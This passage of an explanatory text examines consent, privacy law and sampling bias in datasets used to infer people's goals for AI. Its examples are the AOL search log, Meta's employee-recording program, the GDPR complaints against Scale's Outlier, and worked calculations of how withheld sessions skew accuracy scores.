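Nobody asked AOL's search customers to take part in research, so they had no chance to refuse or to remove a search before strangers read it. Researchers who download a surviving copy of the log can't now give them that chance. Accepting a company's general terms of service is weak evidence of consent to being recorded for research, and no evidence of consent to the other three uses in the table. The log is also of little use for testing value inference, because it doesn't include people's own statements of their goals.

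### Meta's recordings of its employees

In April 2026, Meta told US employees that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and take occasional snapshots of their screens. The program, the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to teach AI models how people use computers. Employees could help "simply by doing their daily work", according to a memo quoted in Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). A spokesperson promised that Meta would use the data only to train models and not to assess performance.

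Training models can still involve making inferences about employees. In a separate memo about the company's wider plans, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth wrote that AI agents should "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". An agent that learns from a correction is estimating what the employee wanted, so someone might accept having their menu clicks recorded but object to the clicks being used this way.

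Employees initially had no way to opt out. By early June, more than 1,500 had signed a petition against the program. Meta then let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, according to a memo seen by the BBC and reported in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026). Pausing helps only when employees can anticipate a private activity, such as opening a tax form, so it would not cover an unexpected message about a relative's illness.

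On June 22, Meta said it would pause the whole program. Paul and Singh reported for Reuters that internal documents showed all Meta staff had been able to open sensitive data from the program, including private conversations and information about performance. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Futurism, citing WIRED, reported that Bosworth later acknowledged the program had fallen short of the standards in its privacy review.

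The documents therefore show that the data were exposed, but not that anyone misused them. As of mid-September, Meta had suspended the program without cancelling it and said participation would be optional if it returned. More than 1,800 employees had signed the petition by then, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). Meta had not explained how it used the data or whether it had trained any models on them.

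### The complaints about Outlier

Outlier is a platform where freelancers write prompts, rank chatbot answers and do other work that companies use to train AI. Scale AI, the US company that runs it, collects judgments like these from more than 900,000 people, according to *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026) by noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna. On October 27, 2026, noyb filed five complaints against Scale, each on behalf of an individual worker, with regulators in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria.

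Scale told The Register that the claims in the complaints were unfounded and inaccurate, and that it disclosed Outlier's practices and required contributors' consent (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). The next table compares the allegations with what Scale has published or said (Popular AI, 2026, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*).

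| Subject | What noyb alleges | What Scale has published or said |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Trackers linked to TikTok, LinkedIn, Facebook and others receive identifiers and page details while people work | Its privacy policy describes sharing personal information with social media and advertising networks for marketing; it denies selling contributors' data |
| Identity checks | Workers must repeatedly submit identity documents and video of their faces to the verification firm Persona | Its policy names Persona and lists selfies and facial measurements; it defends verification as protection against fraud |
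| Access to data | Four workers asked for their personal data and received no answer | It disputes the complaints as a whole |

Scale's documents show that it may collect and share several of these kinds of data. Researchers had also reported finding as many as 19 trackers, along with activity records that someone could use to replay a work session, though these findings may not apply to every worker. The documents don't show what each tracker recorded or whether Scale broke the law, and no regulator had found any wrongdoing by early November.

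Some Outlier projects also use a separate tool that takes a screenshot of the contributor's screen about once a minute. The images can include other tabs and private notifications. Contributors can refuse, but then they can't do paid sessions on that project. Contributors turn on the tool themselves, but Scale states in its notice about the tool that its legal basis is "legitimate interests" rather than consent. That basis requires weighing the company's needs against people's rights.

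### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law. It covers information about any identifiable person, so replacing names with numbers, as AOL did, doesn't exempt a dataset if someone can still work out who the people are. Truly anonymous data are exempt.

Under *purpose limitation*, an organization must state why it is collecting personal data and may not later use them for an incompatible purpose. The law treats scientific research as compatible if there are suitable safeguards. This can help a university that wants to reuse a shopping log to test value inference. A company that wants to train a commercial assistant on the same log can't assume its project counts as research. Both also need a valid legal basis, such as consent or legitimate interests.

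The rules are stricter for information about health, religion, political opinions, sexual orientation and a few other subjects. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the stricter rules also cover information that reveals such facts indirectly, such as the name of an official's spouse, which could reveal the official's sexual orientation. A search log or a list of purchases may therefore need the stricter protection even if it never mentions an illness, because a reader could infer one.

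People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, but it ends permission for future use. Stopping future use is hard once a dataset is public. The publisher can delete Maya's sessions from the website and notify the people known to have downloaded them, but it can't delete their copies.

Anonymizing the data protects participants but can make withdrawal impossible, because the publisher no longer knows which sessions belong to which participant. One compromise is to keep the link between names and sessions for a few months, release nothing during that time, and then destroy the link. This gives participants time to withdraw and a clear deadline for doing so.

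Problems with how data was collected can also affect models trained on it. In December 2024, European privacy regulators issued guidelines on AI models. Fortune (2024) reported that companies that trained models on illegally collected personal data may struggle to comply with the law. Fines under the GDPR can reach 4% of global revenue.

Consent also has to be freely given, which is difficult when an employer asks for it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its 2020 guidelines that employees can rarely refuse without fearing the consequences. As an example of valid consent, it describes a film crew that wants to film part of an office. Employees who don't want to appear get equivalent desks elsewhere, so they lose nothing by refusing.

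An Outlier worker who refuses screen monitoring loses access to paid sessions, so consent would be a weak legal basis for the monitoring. Meta recorded only US-based employees, who are largely outside the GDPR, but they faced the same pressure. This pressure matters for research even where the law doesn't require researchers to address it, because someone who can't refuse to be recorded may stop doing private things on that computer, and the recording will then misrepresent what they normally do.

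### How withheld sessions change a score

Letting people withhold sessions is the right policy, but it affects the results. Suppose shoppers have 1,000 sessions, of which 800 are ordinary and 200 are sensitive, such as searches for a pregnancy test or a cheap way to replace things lost in an eviction. They share all the ordinary sessions but only 50 of the sensitive ones. We test two methods on the 850 sessions they share.

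| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in ordinary sessions | 85% | 80% |
| Right in sensitive sessions | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy on the 850 shared sessions | 82% | 79% |
| Accuracy on all 1,000 sessions | 76% | 78% |

Measuring only the shared sessions overstates method A's accuracy by six percentage points and makes A appear more accurate than method B, although B is more accurate over all sessions. This happens because sensitive sessions make up 20% of all sessions but only about 6% of the shared ones.

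This happens because sensitive goals are harder for both methods to infer, which is plausible when people use indirect search terms or stop searching halfway. If people instead name an embarrassing illness outright, sensitive goals may be easier to infer than ordinary ones, and withholding those sessions would make a method look worse.

We can partly correct the score if we know how many sessions of each kind people withheld. Weighting method A's two accuracies by the true proportions of each kind gives 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%. But this assumes that the sensitive sessions people shared are like the ones they withheld, and people probably share the least embarrassing ones.

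A safer calculation needs only the number of withheld sessions. Method A was right in 700 of the 850 shared sessions. Its accuracy over all 1,000 sessions is 70% if it would have been wrong in all 150 withheld sessions, and 85% if it would have been right in all of them. The same calculation gives 67.5% to 82.5% for method B. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from the shared sessions which method is better.

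The effect can be large in real data. Less than 1% of the queries in Broder's survey were sexual, compared with about 12% in the AltaVista log. If both drew on the same mix of searches, a sexual query was at least 13 times less likely than a non-sexual one to end up in the survey. The browser plugin in the Verberne study could have counted the private searches that participants left out, without revealing what they were.

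Omitting part of every session can instead remove evidence of people's intentions. The shopping dataset OPeRA leaves out checkout pages, where shoppers choose a delivery speed and can often add a gift message. Those choices would help distinguish someone buying a present from someone saving money. A method may therefore score lower on OPeRA than it would with the full record, and a low score may be due more to the missing pages than to the method.

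### How volunteering changes the sample

People who refuse to take part at all are harder to account for, because their reasons for refusing may be related to the values under study. Suppose half of all shoppers care strongly about privacy, and a study asks shoppers to install software that records their browsing. If 10% of those who care strongly agree, compared with 40% of the others, only one in five participants will care strongly about privacy. A program that always answers "doesn't care much about privacy" will be right about 80% of participants but only 50% of all shoppers.

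Paying participants can bring in some people who would otherwise refuse, but it appeals more to people who need the money. The dataset may then include few well-off participants, including few who are thrifty by choice, for testing a method that infers thrift from purchases.

Researchers often adjust for such differences by giving more weight to participants from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. This requires knowing who took part. Because of confidentiality agreements and privacy rules, the manufacturer that supplied the phone data for *Act2Intention* didn't give the researchers participants' ages or genders, or any details of recruitment, pay or how participants could withdraw. The researchers therefore can't say which groups are missing, or whether the 90 participants were ordinary customers or the manufacturer's own staff, who might have felt less free to refuse.

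Even full information about age and gender wouldn't show all the ways people who volunteer differ from those who decline. Two women of the same age may differ in how much they value privacy, and only one of them may volunteer. Researchers could get some evidence of such differences by offering a short questionnaire to everyone they invite, including those who decline to be recorded. Some people will refuse the questionnaire too, so the evidence will be incomplete.

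### A checklist for choosing or collecting intent data

Before using an existing dataset:

- Ask for the wording of the consent form and check whether it covers recording, inference, public release and training AI. Don't rely on the licence.
- Find out what people lost by refusing, such as pay, course credit or an employer's goodwill.
- Look for the number of people who declined and the number of sessions that participants withheld. If the second number is available, report the lowest and highest accuracy it allows.
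- List the pages, apps and times that the recorder skipped, and consider which goals would be hard to infer without them.
- Compare the participants with the people the method is meant for. If the dataset doesn't describe its participants, limit any claims to the sample.
- Use the latest version, in case people have withdrawn from earlier ones, and don't try to identify anyone.

When collecting new data:

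- Ask for each kind of consent separately, and ask about public release only after participants have seen their own records.
- Let people skip a session without giving a reason or losing pay, and count the skips.
- Test where the recording software sends data before the first participant installs it.
- Remove details that identify friends and relatives from written reasons, but keep the purpose, as in "a present for a relative whose kettle broke".
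- Give participants a date until which they can withdraw completely, and explain that nobody can recall copies that others download after that.
- Keep some consenting participants' sessions out of the public release, and offer to run other researchers' methods on them. This also protects those participants' privacy.
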